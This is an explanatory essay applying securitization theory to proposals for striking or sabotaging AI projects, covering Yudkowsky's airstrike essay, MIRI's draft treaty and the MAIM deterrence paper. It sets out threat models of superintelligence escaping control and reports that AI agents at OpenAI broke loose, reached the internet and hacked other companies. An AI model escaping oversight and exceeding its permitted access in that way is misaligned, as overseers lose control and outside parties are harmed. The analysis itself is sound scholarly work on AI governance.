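# Securitization theory and the casting of AI projects as existential threats

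## How an issue becomes a matter of survival: the Copenhagen School's account

Securitization theory, which comes from international relations, explains how a problem comes to count as a threat to survival and so opens the way to measures that ordinary politics would forbid. (In finance, the word refers to bundling loans into tradable assets.) Ole Wæver, a Danish political scientist, worked out the core of the theory in the late 1980s. He, Barry Buzan and Jaap de Wilde gave it its standard form in a 1998 book, *Security: A New Framework for Analysis*. The name "Copenhagen School" comes from the Copenhagen Peace Research Institute, where Wæver and Buzan worked.

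The theory bears on artificial intelligence because several writers have asked governments to act against AI projects in ways the normal rules forbid: destroying data centers that defy an international ban, sabotaging a rival state's most dangerous project, or preparing to stop a Chinese one. Whether a government would act on such advice depends partly on how dangerous the projects are. Securitization theory is about two other factors, who makes the case and whose agreement that person needs.

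### From speech acts to security

The Copenhagen School's account starts from an observation by the British philosopher J. L. Austin, whose lectures were published in 1962 as *How to Do Things with Words*. Most sentences describe something and are true or false, but some are used to perform an action. *Securitization Theory*, a textbook chapter by Baele and Thomson, gives two of Austin's examples, the "I do" of a wedding and the line in a will that leaves a watch to a brother. These sentences bring about the marriage and the bequest rather than reporting them.

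Such an utterance cannot be false, but it can misfire, as when the groom already has a wife or the will lacks a witness. Austin called the requirements for success "felicity conditions". *Securitization as a context-changing speech act* (Vuori, 2025) lists them: an accepted procedure, the right people and circumstances, correct and complete performance, and participants who mean what they say and act accordingly.

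Austin also separated three layers in a single utterance. When a man at the roadside shouts "The bridge is out" to a driver, the words and their meaning are the locution. The warning he gives by saying them is the illocution. The effect on the driver, who brakes, is the perlocution. The man has given a warning even if the driver ignores him. Securitization theorists have argued for decades about whether the illocution or the perlocution matters more for their theory.

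Wæver applied these ideas to the word "security" in a 1989 working paper. The Cold War was ending, and scholars were arguing over whether security studies should cover only military threats or also poverty, migration and the environment. According to Baele and Thomson, Wæver attacked two assumptions that both camps shared: that threats exist as such before anyone speaks of them, and that more security is always better. He gave his own claim its best-known form in *Securitization and Desecuritization* (1995), where he wrote that with "security", "the utterance itself is the act". A representative of the state who calls something a security problem moves it into a special category and claims a right to use whatever means will block it.

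Wæver took his concept of security from the military tradition, not from the everyday sense of feeling safe. In war, as the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz described it, each side tries to impose its will and the loser has to submit, so every other aim waits until the contest is over. A security problem likewise takes priority because it could end the state's existence as a self-governing unit, leaving it nothing else to decide. Politicians can apply this reasoning to a currency or a river as readily as to an army, but when they call something a security problem, they bring in the logic of war. Wæver therefore distrusted the fashion for calling every worthy cause a security issue, and wanted fewer problems treated that way.

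Wæver argued in 1995 that something is a security problem when elites declare it to be one. He quoted Thomas Hobbes, who held that the sovereign has the duty to keep the peace and therefore also judges what endangers it. Rulers can exploit that position for their own ends, and Wæver did not think anyone could wholly prevent this.

### The parts of the theory

The 1998 book developed a set of terms for this argument. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short guide that quotes the book at length, sets out the main ones.

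A securitizing actor is the person or body that declares something under existential threat. This is usually a minister or general, though the book also allows for lobbyists and pressure groups. The referent object is whatever the actor says is in danger and has a legitimate claim to survive. It is most often the state, but it can also be a religious community, an industry, a species or the planet's climate. Buzan and Wæver later used the term "macrosecuritization" for cases where the referent object is larger than any state, up to humanity as a whole.

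An existential threat is one that would end the referent object or destroy what makes it the thing it is. What counts as such a threat depends on the object. For a company it is bankruptcy, and for a state it can be losing the power to govern itself, even if all its citizens survive.

Extraordinary measures are actions outside the normal rules of politics, such as secrecy, emergency powers, detention without trial, sabotage or war. They vary with the alleged threat. A government that presents foreign tariffs as a mortal danger to the economy asks for different measures than one that faces an invasion. Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, reports Wæver's later summary of what such cases have in common, which is that people tolerate the breaking of rules they would otherwise expect everyone to obey.

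The audience is the group whose acceptance the actor needs. It may be the voting public, a parliament, or a handful of senior officers, and critics of the theory have strongly questioned how anyone can tell which group is the audience in a given case.

A declaration alone is a securitizing move. It becomes securitization when the audience accepts it. In Stritzel's reading of the book, the actor makes a proposal and the audience decides whether it will count as real. If the audience rejects the move, the securitization has failed, and the actor who announced that survival was at stake loses some authority.

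Wæver's main example of failed securitization is the collapse of the communist governments of Central and Eastern Europe in 1989. For decades these regimes had met challenges by declaring them threats to the socialist order, with Soviet tanks in reserve. Public consent had always been thin, so its absence cannot explain why they fell when they did. Wæver argues that the ruling elite lost its own belief, and when the crisis came, nobody wanted to stand at the center and issue the call to order. The elite was therefore the audience that mattered. The example also depends on the fact that a speaker needs the means to block the threat as well as the standing to name it.

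Issues can move along a scale from non-politicized to politicized to securitized. The state does not deal with a non-politicized issue, and few people argue about it. A politicized issue is part of public policy, so governments spend money on it, legislatures debate it, and the usual procedures apply. A securitized issue has moved past those procedures. Critical Legal Thinking notes that road deaths and terrorism sit at different points on this scale. Traffic kills far more people each year, but governments handle it through ordinary public policy. Since September 2001, terrorism has served to justify mass surveillance, the suspension of civil rights and wars.

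Desecuritization is the reverse process, in which an issue returns from emergency treatment to ordinary politics. Wæver generally prefers it. He holds that urgency and appeals to loyalty shut down argument and put the public in the position of being protected, although he grants that emergency treatment can also focus attention on a neglected problem. The 1998 book could be read as saying that an issue that leaves emergency treatment always returns to open democratic debate. In *Afterword*, Wæver (2017) drops that idea and calls the formulation unfortunate. His counterexample is the Arctic, where the coastal states averted a possible scramble for territory in 2008 by agreeing to leave their claims to international law and geological science, and so to experts more than to debate. Other issues become risks that officials manage over the long term, which later scholars call riskification to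 distinguish it from securitization.

### What makes a move more likely to succeed

The 1998 book names three facilitating conditions, features of a situation that improve the odds of acceptance.

The first is the form of the claim, which the book calls the grammar of security. A well-formed claim is a short narrative with an existential threat, a point of no return and a possible way out. Without the threat, the issue has no right to take priority over others. If there is no point of no return, the audience can wait and argue. If there is no way out, the audience has nothing to authorize, so a prophecy of certain doom is a poor securitizing move, however frightening.

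The second factor is the speaker's position. A defense minister who talks about enemy missiles can draw on classified briefings, and her audience is used to believing people in her post. A retired schoolteacher with the same information would have trouble getting people to listen.

The features of the alleged threat come third. Speakers have an advantage if they can point to something that already has a bad reputation. The book mentions tanks, hostile sentiments and polluted waters, though none of these forces anyone to declare an emergency. Familiarity with a technology seems to make it harder to cast as a threat. *High vs. Low AGI*, a 2025 paper on the geopolitics of advanced AI, argues that talk of threat meets resistance in fields where people use the technology directly, because their experience competes with the abstract story, and predicts little resistance where nobody has such experience.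 The argument is plausible, but it is more a prediction from psychology than a finding about particular audiences.

These three conditions are looser than Austin's. Under Austin's, a person with no license to marry people cannot marry a couple, however well he speaks. Facilitating conditions, as Vuori stresses, belong to the wider political situation and do not determine the outcome by themselves. A president with a well-formed claim about a feared weapon can still lose the vote. It is less clear how far an outsider can get, because the theory's founders gave two answers. Stritzel points out that in some passages a successful speech creates the speaker's authority, while in others it draws on authority the speaker already has. The difference matters a good deal for AI because many of the people who have called for drastic action hold no public office.

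Vuori argues that securitization is neither necessary nor sufficient for a policy that repels a threat. A government can sabotage a foreign laboratory without declaring anything to its public, and it can proclaim an emergency and then do very little. The theory explains how an actor gets license to act, but not whether the actor then does so. *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), which compares AI policy in the United States, the European Union and China, likewise finds that the theory accounts well for AI's arrival on the security agenda but explains little of what each bureaucracy then does with it.

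### The power plant and the missile

A hypothetical comparison illustrates all the parts of the theory. Smoke from a coal-fired power plant just inside one country's border kills about ten people a year in the neighboring country. Later, the country with the plant fires a missile across the border and kills five.

After the missile strike, the prime minister of the attacked country (the securitizing actor) goes on television. She says that a foreign government has attacked the nation (the referent object), that more missiles are ready (the existential threat), and that the air force must destroy the launch site before they launch (the extraordinary measure). Her audience is the cabinet, parliament, voters and perhaps an ally or two, and they may well agree by morning.

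Now she gives the same speech about the power plant. The death toll is twice as high and will recur every year, yet a request to bomb the plant would probably end her career. Her country will send a protest, demand filters, sue for damages or negotiate an emissions treaty. The pollution is a political issue, possibly a bitter one, handled under the ordinary rules.

The death toll doesn't explain the difference, because the smoke kills more people, and neither event literally threatens the country's survival. The facilitating conditions explain it better. The missile story has a point of no return (the next launch) and a way out (the strike). The smoke will kill about as many people next year as this year, so there is always time for more talks. Missiles come under the defense ministry, whose officials have a recognized right to speak of attack, while the public learns of smoke deaths through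 epidemiologists' estimates, which don't name the victims. People also already fear missiles.

Wæver, following Buzan, also notes that environmental harm is mostly unintended, whereas the field of security developed around actors trying to impose their will on others. The owner of a polluting power plant wants to sell electricity, while someone who fires a missile wants something from the people it is aimed at.

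A skeptic could explain these reactions without a theory of speech. An attack makes further attacks more likely, so hitting the launcher is a sensible response to expected deaths, while hitting the power plant would start a war over a problem that filters can solve. That is a fair point, and the example does not refute it. But the facts can be interpreted in more than one way, and somebody has to offer an interpretation and get it accepted. In November 2022 a missile killed two people in Przewodów, a Polish village near the Ukrainian border. Polish and NATO leaders concluded that it was probably a stray Ukrainian air-defense missile, and nobody retaliated. Conversely, suppose the prime minister produced documents showing that her neighbor had sited the power plant to empty a disputed province. The smoke and the ten deaths would be the same, but bombing the plant would no longer sound absurd.

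### What an AI project consists of

An advanced AI project has a physical location and needs specialized chips, which carry out many simple calculations in parallel. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. Tens or hundreds of thousands of these chips sit in data centers, warehouse-like buildings with heavy cooling equipment, the largest of which can use as much electricity as a city. A training run keeps the chips busy for weeks or months while they adjust the model's weights, the very large set of numbers that determines how the finished model behaves. Researchers and engineers design the run and fix it when it goes wrong, and some of what they know isn't written down. An opponent could interfere with each of these components in a different way. A large data center is hard to hide and impossible to move, the supply of chips depends on a few factories, an intruder could corrupt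 a training run, and a government can refuse visas to staff. The weights are harder to deal with because they are a file, and once someone has copied them elsewhere, destroying the data center no longer destroys the model.

The alarm is about what an AI project might produce. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches human performance across a wide variety of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people fear that no one could control a superintelligence, which would endanger everybody, including the state that built it. Others fear that its owner could control it and would use it to dominate every rival. In both cases there is a threat, a point of no return when the system comes into existence, and a possible way out, which is to destroy the data center where it is being trained. But a data center looks much more like a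 power plant than a missile. It is a commercial building that uses a great deal of electricity, and its owners usually do not intend to hurt anyone across the border. A speaker who wants an audience to accept its destruction has to persuade them that it is a weapon before it has killed anybody.

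## The call to destroy rogue data centers

The best-known attempt to present a data center as a weapon is Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down*, which TIME published on March 29, 2023. Yudkowsky has never held public office, but he co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, and had been warning about superintelligence for about two decades. He was responding to an open letter asking AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for six months. He had declined to sign it because he thought it asked for far too little.

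The essay became famous for its proposal that governments "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". The proposal comes near the end of a longer argument and applies only after most of the world has agreed to a ban.

### The essay as a securitizing move

Yudkowsky's referent object is everyone, and he means their survival literally. He expects that a too-powerful AI would kill "every single member of the human species and all biological life on Earth". He also makes the danger personal by quoting an email from his partner about a child, Nina, who had just lost her first tooth and might not get to grow up.

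The threat Yudkowsky describes is an AI much smarter than people that would pursue goals no one chose. Without hating anyone, it would use up the matter in human bodies because it had no reason to spare it.

He sets no date, writing that nobody can calculate the thresholds in advance and that a lab might "cross critical lines without noticing". In his argument, the first superhuman system is the point of no return, and because nobody can see it coming, the time to act is always now. This helps a speaker create urgency, but it gives the audience no way to check the claim, and each year without a disaster makes it look more like a failed prophecy. MIRI's president, Nate Soares, has since come closer to naming a date. Gioino (2026) reports in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn’t added to his 401(k) in a decade* that Soares puts the odds that humanity has less than ten years left at better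 than even.

Yudkowsky proposes an indefinite, worldwide halt to large training runs, with no exemption for governments or militaries. Governments would shut down the big clusters of GPUs (the chips used for training), track every GPU sold, and cap the computing power anyone may use to train a model, lowering the cap as algorithms improve. If intelligence showed that a country outside the agreement was building a cluster, the members should fear a war less than a breach of the ban and be prepared to destroy the cluster by airstrike. Yudkowsky adds that allied nuclear states should be willing to "run some risk of nuclear exchange" to prevent large training runs.

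Yudkowsky seems to have had several audiences in mind. He praises people outside the industry who hear about the danger for the first time and conclude that maybe nobody should build such a thing. But those people cannot order an airstrike, and he writes that so large a request will succeed only if policymakers realize that their own children will die. In a note he added two days later, he also had in mind the government that might build the forbidden cluster. That government has to believe that the alliance thinks AI threatens humanity, but it need not think so itself. Yudkowsky says the warning would matter just as much if the alliance were mistaken.

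In the same note he wrote that he did not think anyone would adopt the policy and that he expected everyone to die. He published it in case many people one day decided otherwise. This is unusual for a securitizing actor, who normally presents the threat as one the audience can still avert.

### From extinction to airstrikes

The argument has four steps:

1. If anyone builds a superhuman AI with anything like present methods, everyone dies.
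2. One project, anywhere on Earth, is enough.
3. A ban must therefore bind every state, including those that refuse to join.
4. A breach of the ban is therefore worse than a shooting war, and worth some risk of a nuclear one.

The claim that AI will kill everyone starts from how engineers build it. They do not write a model's behavior line by line, and nobody can determine its aims by inspecting its weights. From there, *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a statement of MIRI's position, argues that AI will not stop at the human level, and that a superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, very likely to have the wrong ones, and lethal if it does. To show that machines can overtake people quickly, it cites the board game Go, where AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest in about a year. Yudkowsky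 adds that engineers usually learn from failures, but nobody would survive the first serious failure of a superintelligence to learn from it.

A December 2025 review in Lawfare, which covers law and national security, objected that this thesis is unproven and depends on open questions. A chain of likely steps can also be much less likely than any one of them. Someone who gave each of the four claims in *The Problem* an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole chain about 41 percent, which is terrifying but far below the essay's near-certainty.

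MIRI's researchers reply that the policy does not need certainty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a 2026 conference paper by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, argues that even a 10 percent chance of extinction is unacceptable, given how strictly governments regulate nuclear plants against far smaller and less likely disasters. It cites a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences saw at least a 10 percent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform people at every task. This is a good answer to anyone who wants proof before acting, but it supports a halt much more easily than an airstrike.

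*Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* (Yudkowsky, 2026) contrasts data centers with coal-fired power plants to argue that one AI project is enough to cause extinction. Stopping one coal plant slightly reduces global warming, but shutting down 5 percent of AI research would save nobody, he says, because the rest of the industry would reach the same result a little later. Even if data centers were legal only in Iceland, they could still produce the system that kills people everywhere else.

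The obvious objection is that societies usually cope with dangerous technology by building defenses. Scher and colleagues answer that some technologies favor the attacker, with biological weapons as a possible example. Even where defense eventually wins, an attack may come before anyone has secured every power grid and hospital. This makes it plausible that some defense will fail somewhere, but it does not show that a single system could defeat everyone at once, which Yudkowsky's argument requires.

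For now, a leading AI project could run in fewer places than "anywhere" suggests, because it needs so many specialized chips. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese pause might last a couple of years before somebody else did. But the number of possible culprits grows, because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third each year. At that rate, a result that takes 10^24 arithmetic operations today would take 10^22 in a little over four years. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on algorithms as well as the use of chips.

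If a single AI project is enough to cause catastrophe, a ban fails if any country refuses to join. Early critics pointed out that treaties normally bind only the states that sign them. Yudkowsky conceded this and agreed that an alliance announcing it would strike a non-signatory would be "extraordinary". He offered as a precedent Israel's 1981 air attack on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. It is a weak precedent for a treaty regime because Israel acted alone and under no agreement, and the United Nations Security Council condemned the strike. Yudkowsky defends the strike by its results, since he thinks Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

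His better comparison is with the overall effort against nuclear proliferation. He notes that some people in the 1940s and 1950s wrongly thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from building the bomb. But India, Pakistan and Israel acquired nuclear weapons after staying out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea acquired them after joining and leaving it. By its supporters' own reasoning, a ban on superintelligence could not survive even one such failure, whereas the nuclear regime has survived four.

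The last step in Yudkowsky's argument is to judge whether a breach of the moratorium would be worse than a war. VICE's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* (2023) objects that nuclear weapons exist and superintelligence does not, and that if the United States or China bombed a data center in the other's territory, there would be a war. Yudkowsky replies that a war would leave survivors, and that a threat everyone understands in advance will rarely have to be carried out.

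Whether a strike is worth the risk of nuclear war depends on probabilities that the essay does not supply. Suppose a strike removes a chance *p* that a particular data center brings about extinction, and adds a chance *q* of a nuclear war that would kill a fraction *f* of humanity. If only the deaths of people now alive count, the strike is the lesser evil when *p* is greater than *q* × *f*. If the data center is certain to kill everyone, any strike that stops it meets this condition. But suppose superintelligence has a 10 percent chance of killing everyone, and this site has a 5 percent chance of being the one that produces it. Then *p* is half a percent. If the war would kill half of humanity, the strike is the lesser evil only if its chance of starting that war is below 1 percent. Counting future generations would favor the strike, while the chance that the owner rebuilds would weaken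 the case for it.

Some early readers thought the proposal made sense even at a 10 or 20 percent risk of extinction. Others, who were frightened of AI themselves, thought it was sane only for someone as certain of it as Yudkowsky.

### The dispute over what he proposed

Much of the argument was about what the essay said. VICE reported that Yudkowsky wanted the world to threaten to "nuke countries" that would not stop their research, but he had not written that. In his note of March 31, 2023, he explained that he meant a conventional strike on the data center, even if its owner had nuclear weapons and threatened to use them. The risk of nuclear exchange, he explained, was that the owner would retaliate. He said he supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first and saw no reason to give it up. The essay's text supports his explanation, but it is only partly reassuring, because a nuclear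 war would kill as many people regardless of who started it.

Other critics accused him of calling for violence. He answered that every law ultimately rests on force, since people who defy it go to jail and people who resist jail may be shot. He thought a writer who proposes a law should admit this, a lesson he credited to George Orwell and the novelist Robert Heinlein. For him, the important distinction was between lawful and unlawful force.

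Among readers who shared his fears, some were glad that he had spelled out what it would mean to treat AI as seriously as nuclear proliferation. Others objected that talk of treaty enforcement hid the most radical part of the proposal, an attack on states that had never agreed to the treaty. They also worried that a crude version of the idea would spread faster than the careful one. Within a day or so of the essay's publication, a reporter raised it at a White House press briefing.

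Yudkowsky published *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* in April 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the house of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In it he described lawful force as predictable, avoidable and limited to a few known sources. He argued that private violence would also fail to achieve its aim, because if one company collapsed, others would buy the chips it would have bought. He also complained that opponents had falsely attributed the words "bombing datacenters" to him. The complaint is partly fair, because the phrase leaves out that governments would be acting to enforce a ban. Without those details, his proposal can't be distinguished from a private attack. But the phrase misleads people only about who would act and when, since an airstrike is a bombing.

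### Who counts as rogue

Yudkowsky tells governments to "frame nothing as a conflict between national interests". His practical reason is that if the United States begins the halt, it has to close its own data centers too, so that China can see it is not seeking an advantage. Yet every data center on land is on some state's territory, and a missile aimed at it crosses that state's border. When Yudkowsky explains how the threat would work, he names a country. In 2023 it was Russia, which he imagined facing an alliance of the United States, Britain and China, and in 2026 it was North Korea, with stolen chips and about 50 nuclear bombs.

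VICE called the instruction absurd, given how great powers behave. Yudkowsky has a good reply, which is that even an impartial law is enforced against particular people, and nobody regards a burglar's arrest as a feud between the burglar's family and the judge's. But the comparison works only if the state under attack is subject to the law, and anyone who calls its data center "rogue" assumes that it is.

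Calling a data center "rogue" implies that a rule exists and applies to the site, that the owner has defied it, and that somebody is entitled to judge. In the 1990s American officials called countries such as Iraq and North Korea "rogue states", so the word has bad associations, which is one of the things that helps a securitizing move. Yudkowsky explained in 2026 that he had meant force used "to preserve a previously successful ban from disruption". On that reading, no data center operating today is rogue, because no such ban exists.

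Under a ban, the word "rogue" could apply to very different actors. If a company hid a cluster from a government that had signed, that government could send the police. If a government signed and then cheated, the other members could accuse it of breaking its promise. A state that never signed would be breaking no promise, because under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates no obligations for an outside state without its consent. The Security Council could impose the ban on such a state, because members of the United Nations have agreed to carry out its binding decisions, but Russia, Yudkowsky's own example, could veto the measure.

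A state that never signed the agreement does not violate it by running a dangerous data center. The case for striking that state has to rest on self-defense, and so on the claim that the data center really might kill everyone. If the state had signed and cheated, the attackers could also cite the broken promise. The essay blurs this difference in its sentence about airstrikes, where the country is "outside the agreement" but its data center is called rogue, which implies that the country broke a commitment it never made.

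Yudkowsky's test of whether force is predictable and avoidable separates a warning from a random attack, but it leaves open whether whoever gives the warning has any right to give it. A state that gets a clear warning can avoid the strike by closing its data center, just as a shopkeeper warned by a racketeer can avoid trouble by paying. Yudkowsky grants that force can be predictable and still unjust.

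### The claim in 2025 and 2026

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers. Its central sentence, which the AI news site The Decoder quoted, applies to "any company or group, anywhere on the planet" that builds a superintelligence with present techniques. That sentence contains the essay's first two steps and mentions no enemy or country.

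The book reached people the essay had not. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year, reports that the book became an instant bestseller, that its admirers ranged from Whoopi Goldberg to Steve Bannon, and that Representative Brad Sherman held up the book in Congress in January 2026. Such praise does not amount to consent to an airstrike. *Isn’t it smarter to avoid talking about extinction?*, part of the book's online supplement, says that various officials in Washington agree with the authors but lack the power to solve the problem unless many more officials join in, in the United States and abroad.

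Unlike the 2023 essay, the review lists things that had already gone wrong. Yudkowsky and colleagues recount that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026, got onto the internet, and by July were hacking other companies. They add that OpenAI gave only a partial account at the end of July. Events like these make a securitizing move easier, since the speaker no longer has to ask people to imagine a machine escaping from its makers. They also support part of the argument by showing that a leading company could not reliably control its own systems. Those systems were not superintelligent, however, so the incidents are weaker evidence about whether a superintelligence would kill everyone.

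### From an essay to a treaty clause

MIRI has also written the proposal as a draft treaty, which appears with commentary in the full version of Scher and colleagues' *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Member states would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese company DeepSeek used for its R1 model. They would also monitor any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost roughly $500,000 in 2025.

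A member that suspects another of cheating first asks it for clarification. The accused government has 36 hours to acknowledge the request and five days to answer it. The Council can then approve an inspection. If it finds a violation, it can demand that the government give up hardware, call for sanctions, or recommend what Article XII calls "Protective Actions".

Those actions include cyberattacks to sabotage AI development, the seizure of chip clusters, and military strikes to disable or destroy AI hardware. A member may take them when there is credible evidence that a state or other actor is working toward superintelligence in breach of the treaty, or intends to do so imminently. The actions must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. Except in emergencies, the member should first try measures such as trade restrictions, visa bans and an appeal to the Security Council. It must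 also publish its purpose, its targets and the conditions under which it will stop, and it may not use these actions to annex territory or change a regime.

No one has to approve the attack in advance. The Council reviews it afterward and can act against a member that went too far, but the consensus rule would apparently let either the United States or China block a finding against itself. The safeguards would therefore restrain the smaller members more than these two countries, which are the most likely to attack.

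Article XII also applies to non-members, who have fewer protections because the questions and the five-day deadline apply only between members. Members would deny non-members the chips and promise to assist, or at least not impede, one another's reasonable measures to prevent superintelligence projects in non-member states. A member may leave on 12 months' notice, but it must first hand over or disable its large chip clusters, and it could still be attacked if it later pursues superintelligence.

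The definitions make this power broader than it looks. Article II provides that anyone who develops AI without authorization and beyond the training limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". A government that trained a model on DeepSeek's scale to translate tax forms would fall under that presumption. People do not associate an ordinary data center with hostile intent as they do a missile, but this rule presumes it. Article XII also repeats the essay's difficulty with the word "rogue". It does not use the word, but it describes a non-member as acting "in violation of" articles that the non-member never accepted.

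The precedents cited for the draft are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, the American and Israeli airstrikes on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and the 1998 bombing of Iraq. These show that states will use force to stop a weapons program, but none involved a treaty that gave its members standing permission to do so. The commentary concedes that similar agreements often leave such threats implicit. The draft makes them explicit on the view that deterrence is central to the plan and that clear rules make abuse less likely. The 2026 conference paper by Scher and colleagues is less explicit, saying only that countries could escalate to "other means at their disposal" against a rogue actor.

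Yudkowsky's essay and Article XII call for nearly the same act, but only the essay asks governments to accept nuclear risk openly. Article XII commits members not to treat a proper strike as a provocation and not to retaliate, which might well keep a strike on one member from starting a war with the rest. But the commitment does not bind non-members, which are the most likely to retaliate. The scheme also differs from MAIM, a proposal for rivals to deter one another by sabotage, because under Article XII the two leading rivals would enforce a common rule.

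Both texts are still only securitizing moves. Scher and colleagues say that the political will for such a treaty does not exist. Governments that ratified it would be accepting that the threat is real, and agreeing to the remedy, before any particular case arose. A later strike on a member that cheated would enforce a rule that member had accepted, so it would no longer be an extraordinary measure in the theory's sense. A strike on a country that had never joined would still be extraordinary, and the coalition would have to persuade governments that had not signed to accept it.

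## Proposals to sabotage or strike a rival's AI project

Yudkowsky and MIRI want the great powers to enforce a common rule, whereas Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang assume that those powers will remain rivals. Their March 2025 paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, argues that a state will sabotage a rival's AI project rather than let that rival become all-powerful, and that governments can build a system of deterrence on this. They call the system Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), the Cold War condition in which each superpower could still destroy the other after absorbing a nuclear attack. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit. Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had chaired a federal commission on AI and national security, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

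### A rival's breakthrough as a threat to survival

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to MAIM's critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) explain how a small lead could become decisive through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely by themselves and design their own successors. A country whose AI systems did years of research in a month could pull far ahead of a rival that had been only months behind. It might then develop weapons that nobody else had, including missile defenses good enough to make the rival's nuclear arsenal useless. Promises of restraint would not help much, because the rival could not enforce them afterward. They write that Russia, for example, would take no comfort from an American assurance of peaceful use.

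People would supervise very little of a recursion, so the country that started it might also lose control of the result and endanger everyone, including its allies. A government therefore has a reason to stop a rival's project whether or not it thinks the rival can control a superintelligence. This gives MAIM wider appeal than MIRI's argument, which persuades only people who fear the loss of control. A general who doubts that AI could cause extinction may still fear another country's supremacy.

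*Superintelligence Strategy* describes sabotage ranging from covert cyberattacks to physical strikes on data centers. Hendrycks and Khoja think states could do all of this today. The hardware costs billions of dollars and fills buildings too large and hot to bury easily, most labs have lax security, and powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. They want governments to start with the mildest measures and escalate only if the rival continues, so that each step also serves as a warning.

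Without further measures, the threat of sabotage could lead to panicked attacks based on faulty intelligence. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want governments to make the escalation ladder known, link it to specific national interests, and keep discussing which kinds of research would provoke sabotage. They also want governments to avoid fortifying AI projects in ways a rival could see as drastic escalation. Eventually, governments would verify one another's conduct, for instance by checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centers.

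A government that followed the advice against fortification would leave its most valuable project open to attack by its main rival. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls on states to keep dangerous AI away from rogue actors, which is harder without fortification because weak defenses against saboteurs are usually weak against thieves too. A state could perhaps protect a model's weights closely while leaving the building exposed.

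### Whether China would act and America would yield

In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Oscar Delaney breaks the case for MAIM into three claims and gives his own probability for each. He assumes for simplicity that the United States leads and China sabotages its project, though the logic would also apply if the roles were swapped.

1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 percent).
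2. If so, China will sabotage American projects, and delay them by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If so, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

Delaney draws two conclusions that readers of *Superintelligence Strategy* had often confused. The first is a forecast that sabotage and the threat of it will keep the United States from developing superintelligence alone. The second is a recommendation that governments should want this outcome, because a slow joint advance is the safest path.

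Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25 percent for the forecast, which is valid because each figure assumes that the earlier claims hold. But the second claim counts only attacks that cause a delay. If American leaders held back merely because they expected sabotage, MAIM would have worked perfectly, yet Delaney's second claim would be false. His 25 percent is the chance that China attacks and America then gives way, so the chance that MAIM slows the United States, whether through an attack or the threat of one, should be somewhat higher.

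The first claim, as Delaney defines it, is true only if the Communist Party would lose power or China would no longer be a great power, which is close to what the Copenhagen School calls an existential threat to a state. Nuclear weapons are the main reason to doubt that an American superintelligence could do this. Delaney thinks that an attempt to disable China's arsenal would probably miss some warheads, possibly dozens. An article in Lawfare points out that there may be little to hack, since the first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* adds that an AI would have no reliable way into systems that their owners keep off every network. An AI could therefore be better than people at cyberwar and still be far from able to leave an enemy defenseless.

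Those arguments are about what superintelligence could do, while Delaney's claim is about what Chinese leaders will expect it to do. He notes that influential people in China are more skeptical than Americans that today's kind of AI will lead to superintelligence. Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, examined Chinese policy in CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026). He found that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities but is not yet the guiding aim it is in Silicon Valley, and he thinks it may never become one. Delaney's figure of seventy percent therefore looks high as a description of Beijing today. But he means it as a forecast, and he expects Chinese leaders to see more of what AI can do in the coming years.

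The case for the second claim is that no American promise made before a breakthrough could bind the United States after it. Delaney suggests that American developers could write into their models' rules that the models must never help overthrow a foreign government, but he doubts that the US government would accept such a firm constraint. The case against the claim is that China might fear retaliation or hope to catch up by stealing the finished model. Rivals also routinely hack each other, but missile strikes on another country's civilian AI projects would be far outside accepted behavior.

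Delaney lists five options in order of escalation: cyberattacks, covert physical sabotage, assassinations of leading researchers, conventional missile strikes and nuclear weapons. He thinks each is much less likely than the one before it. The second claim is therefore plausible for hacking but hard to believe for missile strikes. It is still uncertain whether hacking alone could delay a well-funded American project by six months.

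As for the third claim, American voters probably care more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China, and China could make a retreat easier by offering to slow down as well. But hawks might present any concession as surrender, and officials might not believe Chinese threats, since Beijing has issued many "final warnings" followed by little action. The United States could also continue its AI project in hardened sites, or spread its training runs across many locations.

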